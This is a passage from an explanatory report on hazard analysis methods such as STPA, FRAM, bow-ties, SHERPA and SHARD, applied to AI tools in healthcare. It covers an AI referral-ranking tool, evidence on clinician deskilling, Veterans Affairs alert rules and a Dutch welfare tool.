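| FRAM function | "To query a doubtful letter", which needs the original letter and produces a note for the specialist |
| Feedback path in STPA | An arrow from the practice through the clerk to the specialist, carrying news that the ranking may rest on missing information |
| Barrier in a bow-tie | "Clerk queries letters that read wrong", between the cause "letter omits or buries a sign of urgency" and the event "urgent patient in the routine queue" |
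| Assumption in an assurance case | "Clerks see every original letter and query those that seem inconsistent", attached to the claim that the hospital controls H-1 |

The FRAM function records most of the circumstances, including what the clerk needs and how the calls vary. It does not show how much protection the calls give, and its name leaves out the difficult part, recognising a doubtful letter.

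The feedback path shows who would lose information if the call stopped. Without that arrow, everything the specialist learns through the booking process comes from the tool's summary or the letter behind it. This is a strong argument for keeping the call, and it would be hard to make from a list of the clerk's duties. But an arrow for an unofficial habit looks the same as an arrow for an automatic alert, so a reader may assume that the information always arrives.

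In STPA, analysts also consider what each decision-maker believes about the situation, and captured expertise can help with this. Letouzé, André and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating SKM and STPA for Human-Centred Optimization of Sustainable AI-Driven Enterprise Systems*, suggest recording the weak signals and criteria that experienced operators use, and using them in this part of the analysis. Their example is an operator who follows a wrong automatic instruction because nothing reports the true state of the process. The proposal is sensible but purely conceptual, and they warn that it needs a lot of time and expertise.

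A bow-tie is the easiest of the four to show managers. They can see what the clerk protects against and how few barriers would remain without the call. But the diagram doesn't show the variation, and tends to make barriers look independent. A clerk who works from the tool's summary is likely to miss whatever the summary left out, so the ranking and the clerk's check could fail together.

Writing the habit down as an assumption lets a reviewer ask for the evidence behind it and lets the hospital name the changes that would make it false, such as a new screen that hides the original letters. But the assumption contains almost nothing about how the skill works, and it is easy to write one and never look at it again.

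The hospital can use several forms, but it should give the call the same name in each. An engineer who removes the letter from the clerk's screen can then find every place where the analysis relied on it.

### A record for a skill that resists description

Sometimes the interviews end with the clerk saying that a letter just looks wrong. The analyst can still record who has the skill, what they need in order to use it, what it catches and how anyone would notice that it had gone. With invented figures, an entry might look like this:

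- Holders: two of the five booking clerks, both with more than eight years in the post.
- Cues they need: the complete original letter, including its layout and the name of the doctor who wrote it.
- What it catches: in four weeks the clerks queried 31 of 2,400 letters, and five of the calls led to a more urgent ranking.
- Signs of loss: fewer calls per thousand letters, more late changes of ranking by specialists, or a poor result on a set of test letters.

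A fall in calls is weak evidence on its own, because calls would also fall if family doctors began writing better letters. The test letters help to distinguish the two explanations. The hospital collects old referrals, including some that later turned out to be urgent, and asks the clerks which they would query. It can then repeat the test with a comparable set, showing only the AI summaries. If the clerks find the urgent cases from the letters but not from the summaries, the summaries leave out a cue the clerks need, even though nobody can say what it is. The hospital should replace the test letters from time to time, because doctors' writing will change.

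A record of the skill is not enough to pass it on. If both experienced clerks resign in the same month, the hospital will know exactly what skill it has lost but will still lack it. It could prepare by having newer clerks sit beside them now.

### Skill loss as a hazard

An analyst can add the disappearance of a skill to the hazards of the referral process:

- H-4: The hospital relies on a check that staff no longer carry out, or no longer do well (L-1, L-2).

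One could also treat this as a cause of H-1. Listing it separately obliges somebody to say how the hospital prevents it and would detect it, even in a year when no patient is harmed. The check can disappear because the clerks no longer see the letters, because their judgement fades with disuse, or because new clerks never develop that judgement.

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of US health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Industry respondents also named deskilling as a risk in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, for which Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gathered 247 uses of AI from 14 sectors for the Health and Safety Executive, Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. The concern was that workers come to trust the system, grow less watchful,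 and lose expertise that safety depends on. The respondents' controls included training to maintain skills and backup safety systems that do not use AI. About a quarter of the uses involved drafting health and safety documents such as risk assessments, so the ability to spot hazards may be one of the skills at risk. The industry responses are opinions, collected largely through LinkedIn, and Chambers and colleagues did not measure whether skills had declined.

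The best-known measurement is the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Like the clerks' test letters, it tracks a skill without requiring anyone to explain it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and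 averaged almost 28 years of experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. The doctors may have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The detection rate with the AI switched on supports this possibility. It was only 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved unaided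 a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Since such software usually raises detection, either the doctors had declined enough to cancel its benefit or something else had changed.

The fall was largest at the centre with the highest initial rate, which would be expected if that rate was partly luck. It was 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 among the 14 men, a difference that Budzyń and colleagues say needs more research. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found none. It treats the fall as an early signal and adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

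A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3%, then 26.7%, then 27.2%. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and fell to 36.3% without it, but once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, detection in the last phase was about the same as in the first.

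Both results may be right. The doctors in Poland were alternating between days with AI and days without, while those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI. Budzyń and colleagues think their doctors may have become less focused and less motivated when they worked unaided, and focus and motivation would presumably recover faster than a lost ability. Or the experienced doctors in Norway may never have come to depend on the software, since it had not raised their detection rate.

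The Norwegian trial does not rule out a moderate loss either. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held up after AI was introduced, but doctors may improve for other reasons over three years. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

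This evidence is enough for a hospital to justify monitoring a skill, but not to predict how quickly it will decline. The Polish study more closely matches what happens when a tool is unavailable for a day, because staff then have to work unaided in the middle of a period of regular use. A hospital could measure performance on such days, or schedule days without the tool to measure it.

Not every lost skill is a hazard. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he said, the technology could handle many of those complications without open surgery. The clerk's call might also become unnecessary if the tool learned to request missing results automatically. But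 Chehade was describing a success in hindsight, and patients needed surgeons who could open an abdomen until the technology caught up. The hospital should keep the clerk's check until it has evidence that the replacement catches the same cases.

### Whether writing a skill down spoils it

One argument against recording the clerk's habit is that a written rule could preserve one example of the skill while discouraging the rest. Suppose the hospital tells clerks to telephone the practice if the patient has had three or more visits in a month. Managers can count those calls, so a clerk who is short of time will make them and skip the ones prompted by a vague doubt.

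Spangher and colleagues found a similar effect in their models of preference. As a model gave more weight to stated criteria, it lost more of the preference that nobody had managed to state, but the reverse did not happen. They studied software rather than people at work, but a clerk appraised against a checklist is under comparable pressure.

Letouzé and colleagues count less variation in how people work, and less dependence on individual experts, among the benefits of recording expertise. These are benefits when the variation is careless, but standardisation removes a protection when the variation is a nurse or clerk adjusting sensibly to an unusual case.

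Li and Zhao warn that a permanent record of named people's failures discourages staff from reporting the cases an analyst most needs. If the hospital logs which clerk failed to query which letter, the clerks will have good reason to stop mentioning their doubts.

Keeping quiet also has a drawback, because a designer who does not know that clerks read the letters has no reason to keep the letters on the screen. The hospital can reduce the harm by placing the duties on itself. It can require that clerks always have the original letter and enough time to make calls, and set no target for the number of calls. It can count results for the whole office instead of for each person, and let the clerks correct the record before anyone else uses it.

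These precautions would not bind a later manager, who might find the assumption "clerks query letters that seem inconsistent" in the assurance case and start auditing individual clerks against it. This is less likely if the assumption describes the result, for example that the office finds most incomplete referrals before the appointment. The hospital would then also have to find out how many referrals are incomplete, which is much harder than counting telephone calls.

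## Finding unsafe decisions and missing feedback with STPA

If the clerk stopped telephoning family doctors, the specialist would lose a source of information and might never notice. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such dependencies. Analysts take each decision in a process, work out when it would be dangerous, and look for reasons why a person or software might make it anyway.

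### Safety as a control problem

STPA applies an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson published in 2004. In older models, an accident is the last event in a chain of failures, and engineers prevent it by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between one failure and the next. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system's behaviour within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can a missing measurement or a sensible command that comes too late.

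STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, gives commands called control actions to a controlled process and receives information back from it, called feedback. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its belief about the current state of the controlled process. In software, the process model is the stored data the program uses to choose its next command. A controller with a false process model can give a dangerous command even if its reasoning is sound.

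Leveson uses the model to explain an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance by warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, so they added heat. Gas formed, and a protection system that kept liquid out of the flare also trapped the gas. The pressure relief devices could not relieve enough of the pressure, and the reactor exploded. The safety equipment had worked as its designers intended. The operators' process model was wrong, and they did not revise it in response to the alarms because they expected alarms during a restart.

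### The four steps in the referral process

In the first step, analysts define the losses and hazards, which for the referral process are L-1 and L-2, and H-1 to H-4. They also turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy. For example, H-1 becomes "no patient who needs urgent care may wait in the routine queue".

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with the controllers arranged by authority. Downward arrows show control actions and upward arrows show feedback. The table below gives the same information for the referral process.

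| Controller | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Set the urgency criteria; decide what staff see on screen | Waiting times and complaints |
| Specialist | Confirms or changes the ranking | Summary, letter, any note from the clerk |
| AI tool | Ranks the referral | None after the ranking |
| Booking clerk | Books or moves the appointment | Booking confirmation; what the practice says on the telephone |

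The AI tool is a controller here because the clerk books whatever the ranking indicates. If the hospital told clerks to treat the ranking as advice, the tool would instead be a source of feedback to the clerk.

In the third step, analysts ask when each control action would lead to a hazard. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes each unsafe control action in four parts: the source (who acts), the type (one of four), the action and the context.

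| Type | Example from the referral process |
|---|---|
| Not given | The specialist does not raise a routine ranking when a new blood result suggests cancer (H-1) |
| Given | The specialist lowers an urgent ranking when the summary has left out the patient's earlier visits (H-1, H-3) |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The specialist confirms a routine ranking before a pending result arrives (H-1) |
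| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The hospital stops tracking a referral when the patient has an appointment but has not yet attended it (H-2) |

The duration type applies only to actions that continue over time. Changing a ranking takes only a moment, so the example uses tracking instead. The context matters most, because leaving a routine ranking alone is the right decision for most patients.

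The fourth step is to build loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe one could fail to take effect. Thomas and colleagues sort them into four classes. For the specialist and the new blood result, they might look like this:

- **Controller:** The result is on the screen, but the rankings have been right for months and the specialist confirms this one without opening the result.
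- **Feedback path:** The laboratory sends the result to the family doctor, and it never reaches the specialist.
- **Control path:** The specialist raises the ranking, but the booking system does not pass the change to the clerk.
- **Controlled process:** The clerk moves the appointment, but the new date goes to the patient's old address.

Each scenario needs a different remedy. Training the specialist would not prevent a result from going to the wrong place. In the control path and controlled process scenarios, the patient waited even though the specialist made the right decision.

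STPA can also expose a gap that staff already fill with an undocumented skill. The specialist needs to know whether the letter is complete, and the official procedure provides no source for that information. An analyst working only from the procedure could discover that this feedback is missing, but not that the clerk's phone calls sometimes supply it. The analyst might recommend an automatic alert, and a manager might then decide that clerks no longer need time for calls. It would be safer to ask the booking office how it copes with incomplete letters before recommending an alert.

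### A broken alert rule at Veterans Affairs

Thomas and colleagues applied these steps to clinical decision support software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The software shows clinicians alerts, reminders and standard sets of orders. People write the rules for when an alert appears, and the software does not learn them from data.

Each specialty has a council of clinicians that requests new rules. The health IT team decides whether a rule is technically feasible, writes it and puts it into use. The software applies the rule to patients' records, and clinicians decide how to respond to its alerts. The analysts counted harm to patients, staff burnout, slower care and unsustainable costs as losses.

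One of their unsafe control actions is "Health IT team does not fix a rule when the rule is broken." The source is the health IT team, the type is "not given", the action is fixing the rule, and the context is that the rule is broken. The loss scenario involves the feedback path. The team does not know the rule is broken because nobody has submitted a ticket.

Tickets are voluntary, and a clinician may have no reason to submit one when a drug warning fails to appear, because the screen probably looks the same as it would for a safe prescription. The team could look for other signs, such as a sudden drop in how often a rule produces alerts. The VA has this data, but no group is responsible for monitoring it.

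If a clinician eventually reports the fault, the team can consult an audit log, but its entries disappear after 30 days. A rule that broke in March is therefore hard to diagnose in June. Thomas and colleagues record retrieving the audit report too late as a separate unsafe control action.

The rule may have broken because something else changed. About a third of the VA's rules come from its electronic health record supplier. Changes to order names or code sets have disrupted some of these rules, in what the analysts describe as near misses. The supplier does not reliably announce updates, so the VA is several versions behind on some rules. The health IT team often writes extra rules to adapt the supplier's rules to local needs, and the next update can conflict with those additions.

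All this stems from a shortage of people and a gap in responsibility. Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules, which is at least 1,000 each. No clinician or clinical group formally owns a rule after it goes into use, so nobody has the job of checking that it still matches medical guidelines or does any good. In some specialties, such as pharmacy, volunteers do part of this work. Many other groups wrongly assume that the health IT team does it.

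When the VA approves a rule, it carefully records the reason for it, which Thomas and colleagues consider a strength. But that record is not linked to the live rule, so someone repairing the rule later may not know what it was for. The health IT team also does not hear from the people who investigate incidents, even when an alert rule directly contributed to the harm. Repairing the one broken rule would leave all these causes in place. The recommendations therefore include giving rules a formal owner, in a role that would survive staff turnover and reorganisation, and requiring incident investigators to check whether a rule played a part.

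A rule can also cause problems while working as written. When staff record a new weight for a patient, one VA rule updates the dosing weight, which clinicians use to calculate doses. This helps on hospital wards, where doctors often forget to enter a dosing weight. But cancer specialists need the dosing weight to stay fixed throughout a course of chemotherapy. If a patient is weighed at a routine visit, the rule changes the dosing weight and someone has to review the whole treatment plan by hand.

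The problem is probably not limited to the VA. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 93% of chief medical information officers said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction of such software in the previous year. Their own study relied heavily on interviews with experts and did not count how many patients the faults had harmed. They also say that their lists of unsafe control actions and scenarios are incomplete. The appendix contains about 120 unsafe control actions, and the team developed scenarios for only 13 of them.

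### When the component is a learned model

A pharmacist can read a drug-warning rule and compare it with what the software did, but a model that has learned from examples contains no such rule. Its developers choose the data and the type of model, but *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that they do not control what the model learns and may not understand it.

Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA for AI systems and developed a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) through three case studies. The first was a Dutch model designed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. The second was a Canadian system that learns how much insulin each patient needs and adjusts the dose without a person's approval. The third was a group of image generators that artists use to sketch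 scenes for videos.

They kept the four steps but applied them to the model's development as well as its use. In the sepsis case, they analysed data collection, model building and use on the ward separately. One unsafe control action in the data work is selecting input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on these variables could score well on old records yet give no useful warning, because it would flag patients only after a doctor already suspected sepsis.

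The list of losses also grew to include loss of the patient's comfort and autonomy for the insulin system, and loss of creativity and diversity for the image generators. Engineers largely agree that a plane crash is a loss, but there is less agreement about the harms of AI, so Rismani and colleagues recommend consulting the affected communities and published lists of such harms.

The model's place in the control structure depends on how people use it. The sepsis alert is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model controls part of their work. The insulin system keeps adapting to the patient, so its behaviour can change after the analysis is complete, and analysts have to revisit their work.

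The VA's unsafe control action about a broken rule would be hard to apply to the referral tool. Nobody has written down the correct ranking for every possible letter, so the hospital must decide what counts as "broken". It could track how many patients ranked as routine turned out to need urgent care. It could not fix an error by correcting one line, and retraining the model might change the rankings of other letters. Feedback about patient outcomes therefore matters even more than it does for a written rule.

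Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA applies readily to AI, with a few adaptations. Two years later, Kroll and colleagues still consider it an open question whether the method needs to change for systems that developers specify through examples instead of instructions. The case studies do not settle the question. The lead author carried out the analyses, and the one on sepsis relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline. Nobody tested whether the identified hazards were the ones that later caused trouble. None of the cases involved an AI agent that carries out long tasks alone, although Rismani and colleagues expect that mapping who controls what would help there too.

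They also acknowledge a limitation that PHASE inherits from STPA. A diagram of commands and feedback does not describe well how colleagues reach a decision together or influence each other informally. If the specialist and the clerk discuss a doubtful letter over coffee, it is hard to say which of them is the controller.

### Better questions about people

It is easy to write a weak loss scenario about a person. "The specialist was careless" could explain almost any unsafe control action, and it leads to no remedy except being more careful. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT, attributes such weak scenarios to a lack of training in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape design. Many engineers never study the subject, and they often believe they can spot the problems a design will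 cause people because they are people themselves.

Harrington gives the example of a nurse at a Tennessee hospital who gave a patient the wrong drug before a scan in 2017, and the patient died. The nurse's unit was short of staff, and the nurse moved between departments and had less experience in radiology than a specialist nurse. The hospital's drug cabinet had been through a hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training, but nobody had analysed as thoroughly the conditions in which the nurse would use the cabinet. Prosecutors charged the nurse, while the managers responsible for those conditions faced much less scrutiny.

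Harrington wrote loss-scenario templates based on research into human behaviour to help analysts without this training. Megan France had earlier extended STPA's treatment of operators, and Harrington's templates also cover managers and others higher in an organisation. Harrington tried them on the handling of data from over-the-counter laboratory tests in the United States.

Harrington was also one of the VA analysts, and some scenarios in that study give more useful explanations. A clinician may dismiss a warning about a dangerous drug combination because it looks the same as dozens of trivial alerts. Another may type a patient's medication into a free-text note, believing that the software searches notes for drug names. In both cases there is something the VA could change, such as the design of the alert or the information about free text shown on the screen.

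For the referral process, an analyst could similarly ask whether the manager who removed the original letter from the clerk's screen knew that clerks read the letters, and whether anyone would have told the manager if the change caused problems. These questions help only if the analyst can get truthful answers, which takes the kind of interviewing that brings out undocumented skills.

### Outsiders and a welfare tool

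Analysts usually carry out STPA with people inside the system, such as its designers, managers and operators. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) also involved outsiders when they studied Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola uses rules based on the written law rather than a learned model, and the city describes it in a public register of its algorithms.

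The researchers drew a first map of the system, mostly from the register, and asked people to correct it in three-hour workshops. Two participants came from the ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organisations. Two municipal employees took part in a separate workshop. The researchers considered the full method too complex for the participants, so they carried out the STPA themselves using the corrected map.

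Their scenarios follow a wrong decision through the institutions that are supposed to correct it. Suppose a government database contains outdated information about an applicant. The caseworker assumes that Avola simply applies the law, accepts its recommendation and wrongly refuses the benefit. The applicant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city does not track error rates, so staff might treat each complaint separately and never notice that many have the same cause. If so, nobody would ask the developer to correct the tool.

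The applicant might then turn to the ombudsman, who asks how the law was turned into software rules. The city's impact assessment mentions legal tests but does not describe them. An organisation that wanted to go to court would have trouble finding evidence. The city answered the assessment form's question about errors by saying they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

These scenarios are hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. The outsiders improved the analysis by adding complaint channels missing from the register and asking whether the assessments covered the current version of the software. The municipal staff added to it the politicians who commission and approve such tools.

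But no caseworkers or benefit applicants took part, so the map shows how managers and outside experts understand the caseworker's decision, which may differ from how caseworkers make it. An experienced caseworker might have their own way of spotting outdated records, much as the clerk notices odd letters. The ombudsman's staff had doubts about the whole exercise, and one of them observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. Kroll and colleagues are similarly concerned that describing social harms in the language of safety engineering may leave out much of what matters about them.

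### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

Leveson argues that STPA finds causes of accidents that older methods miss. The comparison she considers most scientific, by Jamal and colleagues in 2022, involved a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team had analysed the system with HAZOP, an older method, and recommended 436 actions. The team missed the need to close a gas supply valve when another unit shut down, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

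A second team later applied STPA using only information from before the plant opened, without knowing about the fire. It identified the causes of the fire and the corrections that would have prevented it. It also found other problems, such as commands that could conflict and missing logic in the automatic controls. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the first team, took less than half as much time and knew the plant less well.

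The result is impressive, but the test favoured STPA. HAZOP had already failed to predict an accident at the plant, so it could not have done better than STPA on that accident. To find out which method misses more, researchers would need to apply both to many systems before anyone knew what would go wrong. Leveson, who developed STPA, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons have been done. She adds that many published comparisons match experienced HAZOP users with STPA beginners, which would bias the results against STPA.

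A fertiliser plant is also very different from a booking office. None of the VA, PHASE and Avola studies applied another established hazard analysis to the same process. Their results show that STPA can identify plausible problems in decision processes, but not that it finds more of them than FRAM or careful interviews would.

The evidence on cost is equally limited. Leveson reports that comparisons in other industries found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, especially once analysts had experience with it, but says more comparisons with HAZOP are needed. Rismani and colleagues list the time and expertise STPA requires among its limitations. The number of unsafe control actions grows quickly. The VA's list has about 120, and each may have several scenarios. Language models can draft such lists, but somebody still has to decide which entries deserve attention.

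STPA's findings also depend on where analysts draw the boundary. The VA team had to finish within its contract, so it concentrated on clinicians, the health IT team and the software. It included the health record supplier in the control structure but did not study it in detail. The analysts could therefore show that news of updates often failed to reach the VA, but not why the supplier failed to send it. They recommended investigating the reasons. A wider boundary might have revealed them, but with less detail elsewhere.

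If an analysis of the referral process started when the letter reached the hospital, it would leave out the family doctor's practice. It could still show that the specialist lacks information about missing test results, but it would be less likely to reveal that the practice has no reliable way of sending those results.

Kroll and colleagues warn that an analysis is valid only within the frame its analysts have set, and that the more detailed the analysis is, the greater the risk that people mistake passing it for having a safe system. STPA has no pass mark, so a hospital in effect passes when it has an answer for every scenario on its list, which cannot include scenarios that nobody thought of. A manager could be reassured by a hundred pages of resolved scenarios without knowing that the analysts never spoke to a clerk.

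The hospital can reduce this risk by publishing the results with a description of the analysis boundary, the people the analysts interviewed, and the unsafe control actions they did not pursue. It should also list the assumptions behind each answer so that staff can monitor them once the tool is in use.

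## Checking each task step for errors and barriers

In STPA, the specialist's confirmation of a ranking is a single decision. In practice, the specialist opens the list, selects a patient, reads the summary, perhaps opens the letter, and clicks "confirm". The specialist could select the wrong patient or skip the letter. To find errors like these, an analyst needs a method that goes through the work step by step. Several older methods do this, and they differ mainly in what the analyst starts from.

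| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | A task, broken into steps | Likely errors at each step, with their consequences, the conditions that encourage them and possible remedies |
| HAZOP and SHARD | A diagram of flows, either of materials or of information | Ways each flow could go wrong, with causes, means of detection and effects |
| Bow-tie | One known hazard, with its causes and consequences | The barriers on each path, and the paths that have too few |
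| Failure mode and effects analysis | A list of parts or process steps | A ranked list of failures |

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part or step could fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole system. The team usually scores the failures, for example by severity and likelihood, and deals with the highest-scoring ones first.

None of these methods will examine the clerk's telephone call if it is missing from the description that goes in.

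### SHERPA: steps and error types

David Embrey developed the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) for the nuclear industry in the 1980s. It is one of many methods of human reliability analysis, which engineers first used to estimate how often people make mistakes. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, explain that many practitioners now use these methods mainly to describe errors, because the estimates took a lot of work and were very uncertain.

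The analyst first breaks a goal into smaller goals and steps, with a plan that states when each step applies. This is called hierarchical task analysis. The analyst then goes through the steps with people who do the work and compares each one with a list of 24 error types. Nine concern actions, such as doing the right thing to the wrong object. Five concern checks, four concern obtaining information, four concern passing it on, and two concern selecting from several options. For each believable error, the group records the consequences, the conditions that make it likelier, and possible remedies. One row for the booking clerk might look like this:

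| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Compare the letter with the ranking before booking |
| Error type | Check incomplete |
| Description | The clerk reads the AI summary and only the first lines of the letter |
| Consequence | The clerk misses the patient's third visit in a month, and the patient stays in the routine queue (H-1) |
| Conditions | Sixty letters to book; a fluent summary; a letter that opens in a separate window |
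| Remedies | Software that flags repeat visits; a letter that opens beside the summary; fewer bookings per shift |

The official procedure does not include this step. It is in the table only because the analyst asked the clerk.

In British industry, the analyst should look first for remedies that rely less on people, and only then for ways to make the job easier. That order would put the software flag ahead of the screen change. But the flag would catch only the patterns its designers anticipated, and clerks who trusted it might stop reading the letters, which would lead to H-4. Adding the flag and keeping the letter in view would be safer.

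### HAZOP and SHARD: guidewords for each flow

In a HAZOP, the team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow in each pipe of a plant. Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) adapts this method to information, using the guidewords omission, commission (something happens that nobody intended), early, late and incorrect (which includes a wrong value).

The flow in this row is the summary that passes from the AI tool to the clerk and the specialist:

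| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guideword | Incorrect |
| Deviation | The summary describes the problem as new, although the letter mentions two earlier visits |
| Possible causes | The doctor mentions the visits only in the last line; the scanner cuts that line off |
| Detection or protection | The clerk or the specialist reads the original letter |
| Effects | The specialist confirms a routine ranking on the basis of wrong information (H-1, H-3) |

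The other guidewords help the team consider possibilities it might otherwise miss. "Early" could prompt someone to ask whether the tool ever summarises a letter before the second page has arrived. "Commission" could bring up a summary of a referral that the family doctor has withdrawn. SHARD can find these problems even where no person makes a mistake. But it has no standard column for hurry or inexperience, so a SHERPA row usually better explains why a person might slip.

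*A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) compares a SHARD analysis with hospital records. It covers beta-blockers, drugs that reduce the risk of an irregular heartbeat after chest surgery. Patients who took them before the operation should continue afterwards, but those who have had their oesophagus removed cannot swallow tablets in the first week. The team based its description of the process on published guidelines, so the SHARD analysis covered work-as-imagined. The analysis identified five hazards, and the team considered the most serious to be that a patient receives no beta-blocker. Possible causes included a missing prescription, the wrong form of the drug, a failed pump and an understaffed ward. A nurse might also withhold the drug because the patient's blood pressure was low, perhaps caused by an epidural (pain relief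 given near the spine).

The team then checked part of this hazard's row against 7,202 cases in a public database of American intensive care patients. They looked for statistical links between six variables and used process mining to reconstruct the order of events from timestamps. Low blood pressure was associated with missed doses. Among patients who had taken beta-blockers before chest surgery, the model's estimated chance of receiving them afterwards was 24% if blood pressure was low and 45% if it was not.

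Jia and colleagues concluded from the records that the epidural was not a cause of the hazard, and they left it out of their safety argument. This seems premature. Low blood pressure followed the epidural in 88 of the 141 cases they examined, as clinicians would expect, but none of those patients had both taken beta-blockers beforehand and undergone chest surgery. The records therefore included no epidural patients to whom the hazard applied, and could not show whether epidurals lead nurses to withhold the drug from such patients. Jia and colleagues recommend collecting more data on this group. Their argument still covers low blood pressure from any cause, so leaving out the epidural matters less.

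The database had no information on staffing or equipment either, so the team could not test for understaffing, which they thought might be the most likely cause. Comparing a hazard analysis with records is still worthwhile, because records can reveal patterns that experts did not expect. However, a missing timestamp could mean either that nobody took the action or that nobody recorded it.

### Bow-ties: barriers on both sides

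An analyst drawing a bow-tie starts with a hazard that somebody has already identified and places barriers on both sides of it. One path through a bow-tie for H-1 might run:

third visit mentioned only in passing → *clerk queries the letter* → *specialist reads the letter* → **urgent patient in the routine queue** → *hospital reviews everyone who has waited six weeks* → *patient reports worsening symptoms* → cancer diagnosed late (L-1)

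The right-hand side is useful because SHERPA and SHARD tables mainly cover how things go wrong, so analysts using them can easily overlook what happens next. In this example, the hospital might discover that it has never told patients which symptoms to report while they wait.

The first two of the path's four apparent barriers depend on staff opening the original letter, so the hospital would lose both if it removed the letter from their screens. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) shows a simple way to record such dependence. In an invented example about a driverless factory vehicle, Chambers adds a note beside each barrier on whether it could fail together with the others. Software that monitors the vehicle's AI for odd behaviour might fail along with the AI if developers trained both on similar data. A hard-wired stop button does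 not depend on the AI software, but somebody has to press it.

Chambers still multiplied the barriers' failure rates together as though they were independent, so the estimated accident rate is probably too low. A hospital could add the same notes to a bow-tie diagram without calculating a rate.

### The same infusions under three methods

The British SAM project (Safety Assurance of Intravenous Medication Management Systems) applied FRAM, SHERPA and bow-ties to the same intensive care infusions at several levels of automation. The project included the FRAM study of infusions in the English Midlands and published its final report in 2022.

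FRAM showed why nurses depart from the official sequence, for example because policies on the second nurse's check conflict. SHERPA gives more detail about individual steps, and repeating it at each level of automation shows how the errors change. For example, a nurse can type the wrong rate into an ordinary pump. If the pump sets its own rate, the nurse can no longer make that mistake but may have to notice that the pump is using the wrong body weight. Bow-tie diagrams link such causes to a hazard, such as an overdose, and show which barriers automation would add or remove. For example, a pump that collects the prescription electronically might leave no natural moment for the second nurse's check.

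The project used a toolset called SMART for the bow-ties. Habli, Jia and colleagues developed it because they found general definitions of a hazard hard to apply to large health IT systems, where clinical, organisational and technical factors interact.

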